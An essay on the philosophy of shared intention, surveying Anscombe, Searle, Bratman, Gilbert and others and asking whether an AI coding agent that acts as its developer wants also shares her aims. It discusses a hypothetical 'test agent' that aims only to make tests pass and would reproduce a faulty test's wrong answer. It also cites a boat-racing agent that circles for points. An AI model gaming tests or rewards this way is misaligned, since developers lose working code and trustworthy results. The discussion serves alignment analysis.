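# Shared intention between a human and an AI agent: whether matching actions imply matching intentions

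## What it means for actions and intentions to match

Shared intention is whatever distinguishes people who do something together from people who do the same things side by side. Philosophers of action have mostly discussed small cases, such as two people painting a house, but the idea can now be applied to AI agents too. An AI agent is an AI system, today usually built on a language model, that takes a series of actions towards a goal with little supervision. Its developer, the person or company that trains it, has intentions about what it should do. Suppose the agent does exactly what the developer had in mind. Whether we can infer that it was aiming at the same thing depends on what an intention is and on what it would take for two intentions to match.

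An intention is a commitment to an aim or course of action that guides planning and conduct. It is more than a wish, since a person can wish for fine weather but cannot intend it. It also differs from a prediction, although the same words may express either. "I am going to miss the train" expresses a prediction if the speaker justifies it by pointing at the clock, and an intention if she explains that she would rather stay. Anscombe's influential *Intention* (1957) also distinguishes the two by the kind of justification a speaker would give.

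### Three uses of one word

Anscombe began by noting that people talk about intention in three ways, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) illustrates with its author writing the entry. He intends to finish it by the end of the month, which is an intention for the future. He is typing intentionally, which is intentional action. He is also typing with the further intention of writing an opening sentence, which is the intention with which he acts.

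Intending to do something, doing it intentionally, and doing it with a further intention do not always occur together. Someone may intend to write a book review but not yet have done anything about it, or may drum her fingers intentionally but for no further purpose. For a comparison between an agent and its developer, the intention with which the agent acts matters most, because an observer can often see what the agent is doing without knowing its purpose.

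Philosophers disagree about how the three uses are related. The majority view, which goes back to Donald Davidson's work in the 1970s, treats intention as a mental state and uses it to explain intentional action. Philosophers closer to Anscombe hold that intending to do something already means being in the process of doing it, however little progress one has made. A match between two parties is therefore a match between their mental states on the majority view, and a similarity in how their actions are organised and what each action is for on the other.

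### Content, and the man at the pump

Butterfill (2025), in *Three strategies for shared intention*, separates three components of an intention. The subject is whoever has it. The attitude makes it an intention rather than, say, a desire. The content is what the subject intends, and it distinguishes an intention to cook dinner from an intention to go for a walk. A developer and an agent are different subjects, so whether their intentions match depends on the content.

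John Searle proposed a test for the content of an intention, which Ludwig (2007) adopts in *Foundations of Social Reality in Collective Intentional Behavior*. The test asks what would have to be true for the subject to have carried the intention out. A result can match an intention without fulfilling it. Suppose John intends to fire a gun by pulling the trigger, but while reaching into a drawer for some scissors, he catches the trigger and the gun goes off. Everything he intended has happened, but he has not carried out his intention, because it played no part in causing the shot.

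The content of an intention is also finer-grained than behaviour, since one action can have many true descriptions. A man sawing a plank may also be sawing oak, sawing one of Smith's planks and making a squeaky noise, and he may know about some of these and not others. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Oedipus, who with one blow struck a man intentionally and his father unintentionally. Philosophers therefore say that an action is intentional "under a description".

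Anscombe's main example, reprinted in God and the Good Life's *Anscombe’s Intention*, is a man pumping water into the cistern of a house. Someone has poisoned the source, and the people in the house lead a murderous regime. The man at the pump knows about the poison and knows that the poisoner hopes better people will take power, because the poisoner has told him. As the man pumps, his arm goes up and down, certain muscles contract, the pump clicks out a rhythm, and at one spot the arm's shadow on a rockery looks like a face.

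Anscombe asks "Why?", in the sense that calls for a reason, to find which of these things he is doing intentionally. If asked why he is beating out that rhythm, he answers that he did not know he was, so he is not doing it intentionally. His other answers form a series. He moves his arm to pump, pumps to fill the cistern, and fills the cistern to poison the household. Each item gives the intention with which he does the one before it, and the last gives the intention with which he does all of it.

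In another version of the case, the man knows about the poison but says that he didn't care about it and was only doing his job. He pumps as before and the household still dies, but his reasons stop at the pumping. By Anscombe's test, his answer is not the kind that marks an intentional action. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, however, counts a paid pumper who knows about the poison as poisoning the household intentionally, though without intending their deaths. Either way, his intention differs from the willing poisoner's, even though nobody watching them pump could tell the two men apart.

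### Same movements, different intentions, and the reverse

Searle made the same point about groups in a 1990 paper. When it starts to rain, people sitting around a park all get up and run to a shelter in the middle. On another day, the same people make the same movements as dancers in an outdoor ballet that calls for everyone to converge on the shelter. The people running from the rain each act alone and happen to end up in one place, while the dancers are doing something together. Ludwig concludes that since everything else is the same, the difference must lie in the individuals' intentions, perhaps along with other attitudes.

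According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Shared Agency*, every picnicker and every dancer has an intention they could express as "I am running to the shelter". The dancers differ in having that intention because of another one, which refers to the rest of the company. An observer who knew only each runner's most immediate intention therefore couldn't tell the two groups apart. The observer could learn more by asking about rehearsals or by watching who keeps running if the rain stops halfway.

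Close coordination does not show that people share an intention. Butterfill describes two unsociable people washing dishes in a cramped kitchen who anticipate each other's movements and politely work around them, but who are not washing up together.

People can also have matching intentions while performing different actions. In another of Searle's cases, Jones and Smith are making hollandaise sauce, with Smith pouring and Jones stirring. Their movements have almost nothing in common, but both intend that the sauce be mixed. In a variant, Smith pours for reasons of his own, Jones notices and takes the chance to stir, and each thinks he is exploiting the other. Both may still want the sauce mixed, but they are not making it together. So two parties can have the same aim without sharing an intention, and accounts of shared intention disagree about what more sharing requires.

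Matching words are no more reliable a sign of matching intentions than matching movements are. Butterfill's example is the sentence "The twins intended to win the race". If the twins are running as one team in a three-legged race, the sentence can report a single aim that they share. If they are competing in a hundred-metre sprint with one winner, it reports two aims. Each twin says "I intend to win", but by Searle's test their intentions differ, because what would carry out one twin's intention would defeat the other's. The same problem arises for anyone who hopes that an agent will take over its developer's aims. If a developer says "I intend to keep control of the server" and the agent adopts that sentence word for word, with itself as the "I", the agent will intend to keep control from the developer.

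### A developer and two coding agents

A developer and an agent are more like the cooks than the runners, since they rarely perform the same acts. The developer trains the agent and writes a request, and the agent edits files. Their actions can match only in the sense that the agent does what the developer meant it to do, in the cases anyone has observed. Their intentions can still match in content. Even if people can intend only their own actions, so that the developer cannot intend the agent's, she can intend to bring about a correct program, and the agent can intend to bring about the same thing by other means.

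Suppose a developer wants a program that correctly calculates the number of days between any two dates, leap years included. She cannot check every pair of dates, so she supplies tests consisting of a few dozen pairs with the right answers. One agent, the correctness agent, intends the program to be correct, and another, the test agent, intends the tests to pass. Philosophers dispute whether AI agents have intentions at all, but the example requires only two aims that could each guide an agent's work.

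If the tests are sound, meaning that correct programs pass them and incorrect ones fail, the best way to pass them is to write a correct program, so the two agents may produce identical programs. Anscombe's question "Why?" shows how their intentions differ. The correctness agent fixes the leap-year rule because the program would otherwise be wrong, and it runs the tests to find out whether it has succeeded. The test agent fixes the same rule because one of the tests covers 29 February. It may even intend the program to be correct, as a means of passing the tests. The two series of reasons then contain the same items in the opposite order, and the agents differ only in which item comes last, as the goal for which they do the rest.

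If the developer gave the wrong answer for one of her tests, the correctness agent has reason to leave that test failing and report the error, while the test agent has reason to write a program that gives the wrong answer. Until something like this happens, both agents' actions match the developer's intention equally well, even though only the correctness agent's intention matches hers.

### Intent alignment

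AI safety researchers use a similar concept called "intent alignment". As Paul Christiano defined it, an AI system is intent-aligned with the person it works for when it is trying to do what that person wants it to do. The definition covers the system's motive but not its knowledge or skill. An assistant that buys apples because it believes its employer likes them is aligned even if the employer prefers oranges. The assistant has the right intention but performs the wrong action, which is the reverse of the test agent's case.

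Christiano reads the definition to mean that an aligned agent aims to do whatever the person wants, and buys apples only because it believes the person wants them. Even the correctness agent might not meet this standard. If the developer decided that a rough demonstration was enough, an agent that cared about correctness for its own sake would keep perfecting the program, while an agent trying to do what she wanted would stop.

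Christiano also cautioned against inferring an agent's motives from the objective that its training optimised. Evolution selected humans for reproductive fitness, but it would be a mistake to conclude that this is what people want. Similarly, rewarding an agent for passing tests does not show that the agent intends the tests to pass.

The word "wants" can mean several things. *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) lists six possible targets for an agent: a person's instructions, expressed intentions, revealed preferences (those that show in behaviour), informed preferences (what the person would want if rational and well informed), interests, and values, meaning what the agent morally ought to do according to an individual or a society. If the developer's instruction was "make the tests pass", the test agent follows it exactly and fails only to do what she intended.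 Gabriel illustrates this gap with an agent trained to maximise its score in a boat-racing game, which went round in circles collecting points and never finished the race.

He does not think closing this gap would be enough, because people can form intentions that are misinformed, irrational or harmful, and he favours alignment with moral principles instead. I find no conflict between his view and the present question, because he is arguing about what an agent ought to aim at, and we would still need a way to tell what it does aim at.

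### Whose intention is the developer's?

One person with one intention developed the date program, but most AI agents come from companies, which are made up of many people. "The company intends its model to be honest" is ambiguous, like the sentence about the twins. It could mean that each employee intends this, which is almost certainly false of any large firm, or that the company as a body does.

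Stoutland (2008) thinks that bodies such as corporations and parliaments intend things, and points out that only a corporation can declare a stock dividend and only a parliament can pass a law. Ludwig prefers to explain such talk through the intentions of individuals acting as members of the group. But even if companies have intentions of their own, their members need not share them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of an American graduate student whose rocket research exists because the government wants to win the space race. The student wants a career and a way to pay the mortgage, and does not care about the race. An engineer who trains an AI agent may be in the same position with her employer. If so, asking her what she intends is a poor way to learn what the company intends.

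The guidelines that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic publish on how their models should behave are a better place to look for developers' intentions. They are official statements of intention, but they are written in ordinary language and leave gaps, and some critics of intent alignment argue that there is no definite intention behind them. In their view, one person has conflicting wants, and an organisation has more. Every instruction is ambiguous somewhere, and if the agent asks for clarification it gets more ambiguous language, so at some point it must stop asking and act. Instructions also conflict, as when a developer wants code that is both fast and easy to maintain. The agent must also work out who counts as the developer, and what to do when a disgruntled programmer takes over the channel through which instructions arrive. The critics say that to handle all this as the developers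 would wish, an agent would need something close to a full account of what they would want on reflection, and that without one there is no single coherent intent for it to match.

Defenders of the idea concede much of this. They accept that people have few long-term intentions and that a company has no settled view on most situations its agents will meet. They have in mind only following an instruction, over the short term, as the person who gave it meant it. Someone who asks for a working program by this afternoon does intend something, even if her other wants are confused. The critics answer that short-term instructions can also be ambiguous or come through a stolen channel.

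The defenders seem right about cases like the date program. The developer's intention is vague at the edges (she may never have thought about dates before the modern calendar), but a program built to reproduce a wrong answer in her tests still would not carry it out. The critics' argument is stronger when nobody at the company has considered the situation and the guidelines do not cover it. Gabriel, drawing on the philosopher Michael Bratman, notes that intentions usually belong to partial plans, which people fill in as they go, and that an agent working quickly could reach the unfilled parts before any human does. In those parts, the developer does not yet have an intention that the agent's could match.

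## Sharing an intention as interlocking personal intentions

Bratman also bases his account of shared intention on his idea that people fill in their plans as they go. He developed the account in papers from 1992 onwards and in the book *Shared Agency* (2014). Saying that two companions out for a walk share an intention, while two strangers walking side by side do not, names the difference between the pairs but doesn't explain it. Bratman therefore asks what a shared intention does for the people who have it, and which ordinary attitudes could do the same.

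Bratman holds that a shared intention coordinates people's actions and planning and gives them a framework for bargaining. The course notes *Bratman on Shared Intentional Action* use the example of two people who intend to cook dinner together. They prepare the ingredients in the right order, and each brings food and tools that go with what the other is bringing. If they disagree about what to cook, they bargain on the assumption that they will cook together.

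Bratman claims that ordinary intentions, connected in the right way, can do all three jobs without a group mind or a special kind of intention. He offers his conditions as sufficient for sharing an intention. In 1992 he also thought them necessary, but by 1997 he allowed that some other arrangement might do the same jobs. So two people who don't meet one of the conditions may still share an intention.

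### Bratman's conditions

Bratman requires each person in a joint activity J, such as painting a house, to intend that they J. Searle had already doubted that anyone could have such an intention, because a football player cannot execute a pass play by himself. The lecture slides *Two Objections to Bratman* give Bratman's answer that people often intend things that depend on what others do, as when a parent intends that their son tidy his room.

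A shared intention requires more than each person intending that "we" do something. Ludwig, in *Shared Agency in Modest Sociality*, imagines four people with flats around a courtyard who have all picked the national anthem for an audition. Each knows that the other three practise it at six o'clock with their windows open, but doesn't know that they know the same about him. Each intends that the four of them sing it together, and brings this about by joining in at six. They do sing it together, but not intentionally, because nobody's plan treats the others as also intending to sing together. So Bratman also requires each person to intend that they act together by way of the other's intention as well as his own.

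This excludes some ways of forcing a partner to take part. A man who ties up his rival and drives him to New York in the boot of a car intends that they go to New York, and they do, but not because of anything the rival intends. Roth (2004), in *Shared Agency and Contralateral Commitments*, notes that Bratman had coercion in mind when he made it a condition that people act because of each other's intentions.

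Suppose two people intend to paint a house together, but one plans to paint all of it green and the other all of it purple. Bratman says that they do not yet share the intention, because their subplans (their detailed plans for carrying out the main intention) do not mesh. Subplans mesh when it is possible to carry them all out together. They can mesh without being the same, as when one person plans to scrape off the old paint and the other to put on the new. The painters do not have to settle everything in advance, as long as each intends that their plans will fit. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, an accidental fit is not enough. If both happened to choose green, but neither would adjust if the other's plans changed, they would lack the cooperative attitude that sharing requires.

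People can share an intention even if their plans do not mesh completely. In chess, each player's plan to win requires the other's to fail, but their plans for playing the game still fit together. Ludwig adds the case of Sue and Jake, who agree to paint half a house each, starting on opposite sides and working clockwise. They misunderstand each other about where Jake is to begin, so the halves come out unequal, but they still paint the house together intentionally. He contrasts them with two mafiosi from rival families, each under orders to kidnap the other and take him to New York. Each plans to lure the other to the same deserted lot, and each knows the other's plan. Their plans mesh until they get there, and each intends that they both go to New York, but they do not share that intention. Ludwig suggests that people who share an intention must aim to agree, within some margin of error,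 about what each of them is doing, though he admits that he does not know exactly where to draw the line.

Bratman adds that the participants should adjust their plans and actions to each other's in ways that serve the joint aim. He recognises exceptions, such as two singers who perform a duet but would refuse on principle to help a partner who faltered. Ludwig mentions saboteurs whose orders forbid them to contact each other during a mission.

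In the full version, each person also believes that the two of them will succeed if both keep their intentions, and each would drop their own intention if the other did. All of this must be common knowledge, meaning that both know it, each knows that the other knows it, and so on.

Ludwig questions whether these further conditions belong in the account. Suppose people in a desperate situation form interlocking intentions, with little hope of success and no assurance that the others will persist, and then succeed. If they acted together intentionally, their interlocking intentions were enough, and if they did not, he cannot see how more confidence would have changed that. He thinks the further conditions make a shared intention more stable, but a sufficient condition can include unnecessary requirements, such as that everyone wear an orange hat.

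### Different reasons for one activity

People who share an intention need plans that mesh, but they can have different reasons for those plans. Legislators from rival parties can pass a law together even if each side's reasons for supporting it are unacceptable to the other. Bratman's three jobs help to explain this, because the legislators can divide up the drafting, schedule the votes and bargain over clauses without agreeing on why the law is a good idea. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, however, Raimo Tuomela's later work requires a group reason that all participants share, and Christine Korsgaard thinks people who interact must treat each other's reasons as reasons for themselves.

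Some motives do seem to undermine shared intention, such as wanting to control the other person. Roth (2014) gives a milder case in *Prediction, Authority, and Entitlement in Shared Activity*. He wants a friend to join him at a demonstration that the friend supports but would never get around to attending. He proposes lunch and a film nearby, with too short a gap between them for work, and correctly predicts that the friend will join in when they "come across" the protest. Although his motive is harmless, Roth thinks his earlier intention that they join the protest was not a commitment to a shared activity, because he was using the friend's predictable behaviour for his own purposes. He concedes that if the friend keeps marching despite real opportunities to leave, they are eventually protesting together.

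Roth and the legislators seem to differ in their plans. A legislator with an unwelcome reason can still put her proposals to her rival and let him accept or reject them. Roth's plan for getting to the protest bypasses his friend's decision, at least until they arrive. A bad motive undermines the sharing of an intention most when it leads to a plan like this.

### Is a "we-intention" something new?

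Bratman joined a dispute about whether ordinary intentions could be enough for acting together. In 1988, Tuomela and Kaarlo Miller proposed that a member of a group has the right kind of intention for acting together if she intends to do her part, believes that the conditions for success hold, and believes that the members mutually believe this.

Searle replied with the example of a class of business school graduates who have learned Adam Smith's theory that people who pursue their own interests end up benefiting everyone, as if guided by an invisible hand. Each graduate intends to do his part in helping humanity by getting rich. As Tieffenbach (2013) presents the case, the graduates have the same ultimate goal and are aware of each other's intentions. They seem to satisfy Tuomela and Miller's analysis, but they are not acting together. Searle thought that cooperation was missing, and that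 Tuomela and Miller could not simply add it. If each graduate must intend to do his part in a *shared* activity, the analysis relies on the notion it was supposed to explain.

Searle concluded that acting together requires a "we-intention", which cannot be broken down into ordinary intentions. Each person has this intention in his own head. A football player, for example, has a we-intention that the team execute a pass play, and he blocks an opponent as his part of it. Someone can even have a we-intention to push a stalled car when the person beside him is only stretching his calves before a run, or when he is hallucinating that person.

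In his earlier paper on Searle, Ludwig answers that positing a new kind of intention labels the problem without solving it, because we still need to know how the new kind differs from the old. He imagines a driver pushing a car alone until someone comes to help. The driver now intends to push it with the helper, which changes what he intends, but it is hard to believe that he has switched to a different kind of intending. People also don't seem to reason differently when they decide whether to join in with others. Ludwig therefore looks for the difference in the content of the intention. He claims only that we can understand we-intentions with the concepts we already use for individuals, not that they reduce to intentions about one's own separate actions.

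His most telling case concerns three inmates of widely separated institutions for the criminally insane. Each dreams that an angel has assigned them a part in a mission to blow up the Golden Gate Bridge, with partners who must remain unknown. One is to mine the north tower, one the south tower and one the main span. They escape and, by coincidence, set their explosives on the same day, destroying the bridge. All three have the we-intention that Searle describes, and their parts fit together, but they have not blown up the bridge together intentionally. Searle could reply that he was only describing each participant's state of mind, but then he would have no account of what connects the participants.

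Bratman's conditions supply some of that connection, and they also deal with the business school case. A graduate may plan to help humanity by driving his classmates out of business, in which case he doesn't intend their plans for helping humanity to mesh. The bridge case is harder because the inmates seem to have interlocking intentions and meshing plans but don't know about each other. This counts against Ludwig's later suggestion that interlocking intentions might be enough by themselves for shared intention.

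### Authority over a partner's plans

Forming an intention settles what one will do. Someone who intends to dine at home tonight has stopped deliberating about it and can start shopping. But if Ann intends that she and Ben dine together, she seems to be settling what Ben will do as well, even though part of a shared activity must be up to him. David Velleman raised this problem in 1997, and Roth argues that the obvious solutions fail.

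Velleman's own solution was that Ann and Ben each intend to dine together on condition that the other does too. Roth objects that Ann's intention then depends on Ben's, which depends on hers, so in effect it depends on itself and doesn't settle whether they will dine together. She could drop her intention for no reason, and since his would then lapse, she would have broken no commitment. Another solution is that each person intends only his or her own part. But if Ann's part in a walk with Ben is to keep a certain pace, she could do her part and also trip him.

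Bratman argues that Ann can intend that she and Ben dine together if she can reasonably predict that Ben will form the matching intention. Similarly, a person can intend to sunbathe this afternoon without controlling the weather if she can reasonably expect sun. Roth replies that Ann cannot rely on Ben's intention unless she thinks it will be effective, and it will be effective only if she intends the dinner too. So she has to predict her own intention before she forms it, and once she has done that, she has nothing left to decide. Roth grants that this argument works only against a simple version of the predictive view and not against Bratman's own.

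Roth's other objection is that Bratman gives a partner too little authority. Suppose a man intends to give Mark ten dollars in accordance with Mark's own intention to get ten dollars from him. If the man changes his mind, he has let himself down, but he has broken no commitment to Mark. Roth thinks that people who act together have a stronger claim on each other than this. If Jack and Sue are walking together and Jack strides ahead, Sue has a standing to object that a passer-by lacks.

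Bratman has a partial answer. Because Jack intends that their plans mesh, he must slow down to be consistent, and where he owes Sue something more, ordinary moral principles about raising expectations can explain why. Margaret Gilbert treats the obligation as part of what it is to share an intention. Roth's complaint seems fair as a description of how walkers treat each other, but it is weaker evidence that people without such claims on each other cannot share an intention, since their intentions could still do the three jobs Bratman describes.

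### Sharing as a way of reasoning

Natalie Gold and Robert Sugden object that all of these accounts begin with the finished intention, and so miss what is collective about it. In a 2007 passage reproduced in the lecture slides *From Team Reasoning to Shared Intention*, they argue that shared and individual intentions differ in the reasoning that produces them. They think shared intentions come from "team reasoning". As Michael Bacharach defined it, someone who reasons this way asks which of the combinations open to the team would be best, with one action for each member, and then carries out the action that falls to her.

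The standard illustration is a game called Hi-Lo. Two players each choose Hi or Lo without communicating. With payoffs of 2, 1 and 0, the game looks like this:

| | Partner picks Hi | Partner picks Lo |
|---|---|---|
| **You pick Hi** | 2 each | 0 each |
| **You pick Lo** | 0 each | 1 each |

Picking Hi is surprisingly hard to justify by individual reasoning, even though it looks like the obvious choice. An individual reasoner asks what is best for her given what her partner will do. If *p* is the probability that he picks Hi, then Hi is worth 2*p* to her on average and Lo is worth 1 − *p*, so she should pick Hi only if *p* is greater than 1/3. She cannot work out *p* just from knowing that he is rational, because his best choice depends in the same way on what he expects of her. If both expect Lo, each does best by picking Lo. A team reasoner instead asks what "we" should do. She compares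 the four combinations, sees that both picking Hi is best, and does her part by picking Hi.

An individual reasoner who is 90% confident that her partner will pick Hi also picks it, since it is worth 1.8 to her and Lo only 0.1. Her choice and payoff then match the team reasoner's. They would choose differently only if her expectations changed. If she thought her partner had only a 1/4 chance of picking Hi, Hi would be worth 0.5 to her and Lo 0.75, so she would switch to Lo. On Bacharach's definition, the team reasoner would still pick Hi, as long as both players could still pick it. The players always receive the same payoff, so they want the same outcome, but on this view two individual reasoners who both pick Hi do not share an intention.

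In Elisabeth Pacherie's (2013) account of team reasoning, two people share an intention if each thinks of herself as a member of a two-person team, each believes that the other does too, each reasons that some action is best for the team, and each therefore intends to do her part. Pacherie wanted an account that requires less thinking about other minds than Bratman's, but she accepts that his fits some joint actions better. A possible objection, given in the slides, is that people might meet some of these conditions while doubting that their partners do. Each might play along partly to look like a good team player, and could reasonably deny that they shared an intention. Team reasoning may therefore also need something like common knowledge.

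### The developer and her two agents

This section assumes for now that an AI agent can have the kinds of intentions, beliefs and plans these accounts mention. Bratman designed his conditions for small groups in which nobody has authority over anyone else, so a developer and her agent are not one of his central cases. His conditions can still be checked against the two coding agents, taking the joint activity to be producing a correct date program.

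Suppose the correctness agent, which has the developer's aim, cares about correctness for its own sake and treats her request only as an occasion to pursue it. Like the singers in the courtyard, it expects her contribution and uses it, but it does not intend that they produce the program through her intention. So an agent can have exactly the developer's aim and still not share her intention. To share it in Bratman's sense, the agent would have to intend that the two of them get the program right, and be ready to fit its plans to hers.

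The test agent's ultimate goal is for the tests to pass. If it merely foresees that the program will be correct, it does not intend the joint activity. If it intends correctness as a means of passing the tests, it may well intend that it and the human produce a correct program. Its different reason for intending this is no more of an obstacle to sharing the intention than the legislators' reasons were. Sharing an intention does not require identical aims, since a freelance programmer who cares only about her fee can share an intention with her client.

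The test agent does not meet the meshing condition. The developer plans to use the tests to catch errors, and to correct any test that turns out to be wrong. Suppose she forgets that 1900 was not a leap year and writes a test in which 1 March 1900 comes two days after 28 February, when the right answer is one. The test agent plans to make the program answer "two", so its plan and her plan for a correct program cannot both succeed. If she had made no mistakes, the two plans would have meshed, but only by accident, because the agent did not intend to keep them compatible. The same would be true of the freelancer if she was prepared to exploit a faulty test to get paid.

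The agents also differ in what they respond to. The test agent responds to the test file, not to the developer. If she corrects the faulty test, the agent changes the program to match, and may look very cooperative. If she points out the mistake in a message without changing the test, the agent goes on answering "two".

Neither agent clearly meets the condition that each party would drop the intention if the other did. The developer could replace the agent, and the correctness agent might keep working after she had lost interest. This failure matters little if Ludwig is right about people who persist without assurance from each other.

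The failure of common knowledge matters more. The developer cannot tell from a correct program which agent she has. Even if the agent did intend to work with her, by way of her intention and with plans that fit hers, its intention would not yet be common knowledge between them. The saboteurs' case suggests that two parties can share an intention without being in touch, but the saboteurs knew about each other from their orders. The inmates had no such information, and they did not act together, although their plans fitted and the bridge came down. A developer who has seen only correct programs is somewhere between the two cases, and how close she is to the saboteurs depends on what else she knows about the agent.

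## Sharing an intention as a joint commitment

Margaret Gilbert gives more weight than Bratman to what walkers owe each other, because she thinks a shared intention is itself a commitment between the people who share it. In *Shared intention and personal intentions* (Gilbert, 2009), she argues that people share an intention if and only if they have a joint commitment to "intend as a body" to do something. Two or more people make a joint commitment together, and none of them can cancel it alone. It can exist even when their private intentions don't match it, because it isn't made up of those intentions. On this view, an AI agent could share its developer's intention while privately aiming at something else.

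### Three tests for an account of shared intention

Gilbert proposes three tests that any account of shared intention should pass. She illustrates one of them, the obligation criterion, with two people walking to a nearby town. Queenie and Rom share an intention to go shopping there, and they have to keep up a certain pace to arrive in time. When Queenie slows down, Rom asks her with mild reproach to hurry up, and she says sorry. By apologizing, she accepts that he was in a position to complain. Gilbert concludes that people who share an intention owe each other the actions it calls for.

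She means "owe" in a strong sense. Rom has a right to have Queenie keep up, so he can demand it as something that is already his. An armed robber can order someone to hand over money, but he has no standing to demand it. The obligation is not moral. Two people who share an intention to do something evil owe each other their parts in it, even though neither ought to go through with it.

Later, Queenie stops and says she isn't going any further. Rom may well think that she can't just decide that, but he would have reacted differently if she had asked whether he minded. By the concurrence criterion, nobody can change, cancel or withdraw from a shared intention without the others' agreement, unless they have arranged otherwise. In *A Simple Theory of Acting Together*, Gilbert (2022) gives an example of such an arrangement, in which Patty runs into Fred on Fifth Avenue and they walk along together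 on the understanding that they will do so for as long as it suits them both, so Patty can stop when she likes. The concurrence criterion is a problem for accounts like Bratman's, which rely on personal intentions, because anyone can drop a personal intention by changing her mind.

According to the disjunction criterion, people can share an intention without having matching personal intentions. Ned and Olive plan to hike to the top of a hill. Ned soon realises this will be too much for him and decides to go only halfway, but puts off telling Olive. They meet Pam, who asks how far they intend to go, and Olive says that their intention is to hike to the top. Gilbert thinks Olive's statement is true, and that it would still be true if Olive had secretly decided to stop halfway as well.

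Gilbert also supports this criterion by looking at how people make agreements. If Gina suggests going to the library this afternoon and Harry says "Sure", Gina can immediately tell someone else "We intend to go to the library". Bratman himself points out that an agreement does not guarantee that either person intends to keep it. So if an agreement is enough for a shared intention, as Gilbert thinks, people can share an intention without having matching personal intentions.

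### How a joint commitment works

In *Joint Commitment*, Gilbert (2015) begins with the commitment involved in an ordinary decision. Sophia decides to have lunch at Cafe Rosso, then absent-mindedly walks the other way. She has made a mistake, even if she chose the café on a whim, because she hasn't changed her mind. Sophia made this commitment alone and can cancel it without anyone else's agreement.

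People make a joint commitment by openly expressing that they are ready to be bound together, and this must be common knowledge between them. If Bob asks Lily "Shall we dance?" and she answers "Yes! Let's", they are jointly committed. To intend something "as a body" is, roughly, to act and speak as far as possible as a single agent with that intention would. Gilbert calls people with a joint commitment a "plural subject", but she does not mean that they form a new centre of consciousness.

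This explains why her account passes her own tests. Bob and Lily made the commitment together, so neither can cancel it alone, and each can object if the other fails to act on it, because both helped to settle what each of them ought to do. The commitment also remains if one of them privately changes their mind. Smith (2015), in *Shared Agency on Gilbert and Deep Continuity*, compares it to a promise. Someone who has promised to return a book is bound until she returns it or the owner releases her, even if she no longer intends to return it. By contrast, a shared intention in Bratman's sense ends as soon as either person drops their part of it.

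### An agreement nobody means to keep

Gilbert's 2022 paper gives a harder case for the disjunction criterion. Marta and José are walking to the bank together, but since settling on this goal, each has privately decided that they should not get there. Marta plans to start a nasty quarrel about halfway there, and José plans to complain about his knee. Gilbert says that getting to the bank can still be their collective goal.

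Bratman considers a version in which Marta and José's agreement is insincere. He concludes that they do not share an intention, because neither intends that they walk to the bank. A shared intention should help explain why people's actions fit together, but what Marta and José intend would explain why their walk breaks down. Their agreement may have created obligations, and each may deserve criticism for ignoring them, but Bratman thinks even this needs support from a norm about what people owe each other after such an exchange.

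He suggests that our everyday idea of acting together covers both what acting together is, which he explains with interlocking plans, and what people who act together normally owe each other. The two are connected, since recognising an obligation can help someone stick to an intention, but he thinks it is a mistake to infer either one directly from the other.

Gilbert's published response to Bratman, *Creature Construction and the Morality of Shared Agency*, focuses on stability rather than insincere agreements. She imagines a customer, Dee, who wants to buy human-like creatures that will carry a heavy table up her steps and play string quartets. Dee worries that a creature from the Bratman firm will change its mind and quit. She buys from the Gilbert firm, whose creatures can make joint commitments.

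This is a good argument that joint commitments help people to persist, but Bratman could accept it, because he allows that obligations can support intentions. It doesn't settle the case of Marta and José, whose commitment may be stable although neither plans to honour it. Gilbert can say that the commitment still gives them a reason to keep walking, and that the collective goal may eventually guide what they do. But it will do so only if one of them starts to act on that reason, and until then the commitment doesn't explain anything they do.

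Michael and Butterfill (2022), in *Intuitions about Joint Commitment*, tested the hill walk example on people recruited online. Each of 92 participants read one of three stories and rated, on a five-point scale, how much they agreed that Olive's statement to Pam, "Our intention is to hike to the top of the hill", was accurate. Average agreement was 4.56 when Ned and Olive had not changed their minds, 2.43 when both had secretly decided to turn back, and 2.86 when they had only met on the path while hiking separately. Gilbert's view predicts that the secret decisions make no difference. A second experiment, in which Olive said "We will walk to the top of the hill", produced a similar pattern.

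The three stories made no significant difference to whether participants thought Ned and Olive were obligated to reach the top. Participants may not have understood words like "intention" as Gilbert does, and Michael and Butterfill conclude that intuitions may be a poor basis for theories of joint action. But the result matters more for Gilbert's theory than for most, because she says that people who share an intention understand that it obligates them.

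### Is a joint commitment enough, and is it necessary?

Kopec and Miller (2018), in *Shared Intention Is Not Joint Commitment*, argue that the answer to both questions is no. They imagine a government that asks for volunteers to build a bridge in wartime. Every volunteer is a conscientious objector. The volunteers all publicly agree to build it as a team, but each then loses equipment or mixes the concrete wrongly, and they never finish. An official who realised what was happening could truthfully report that the volunteers do not share an intention to build the bridge.

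Gilbert might reply that the volunteers never made a joint commitment, since she requires people to be ready to commit as well as to say that they are. Kopec and Miller answer by changing the example so that the volunteers begin sincerely and turn to sabotage only after learning that the war is unjust. They also ask why personal intentions should matter so much when people form a shared intention and not at all afterwards.

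A better reply for Gilbert is that being ready to be bound by an agreement is different from intending to keep it. A tenant can sign a lease knowing that it binds him while planning to leave without paying. If Marta and José, or the volunteers, were ready to be bound but didn't intend to keep their agreement, they still have a joint commitment. This keeps her account consistent, but it means that a joint commitment can exist while nobody is trying to do what it requires. The official's report seems the more natural use of "shared intention".

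Kopec and Miller argue that a joint commitment is unnecessary, using the case of two strangers picked for a shop promotion. Each will win a $500 gift certificate if together they bring four ice cream sundae ingredients to a checkout within twenty seconds. The buzzer sounds before they can talk. They run to opposite sides of the shop, glancing back to check that the other is doing the same, and they succeed. They acted together, but according to Kopec and Miller, neither could have justly rebuked the other for wandering off to do her usual shopping. This case is less convincing than the bridge case, because Gilbert allows people to express readiness without words, and she could say that the strangers did so by setting off and looking back.

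### One intention with two subjects

Some philosophers think that two people can literally share one intention, as siblings share a parent. In *How To Share An Intention*, Velleman objects that Bratman and Searle describe only separate intentions. He derives his own account of a literally shared intention from Gilbert's notion of a "pool of wills". Butterfill calls the idea of one intention with several subjects the plural subject strategy. Unlike Gilbert's "plural subject", his term does not imply that the people have a joint commitment.

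Butterfill distinguishes this approach from an aggregate strategy, which attributes the intention to a separate entity made up of the people. For example, protesters who block an entrance form a barrier, which can survive when one of them leaves and another steps in. An aggregate's aims can also differ from those of all its members, as when a group acts on a preference for pubs although everyone in it prefers wine bars. A reductive strategy, such as Bratman's, explains shared intention using only individuals and their ordinary attitudes.

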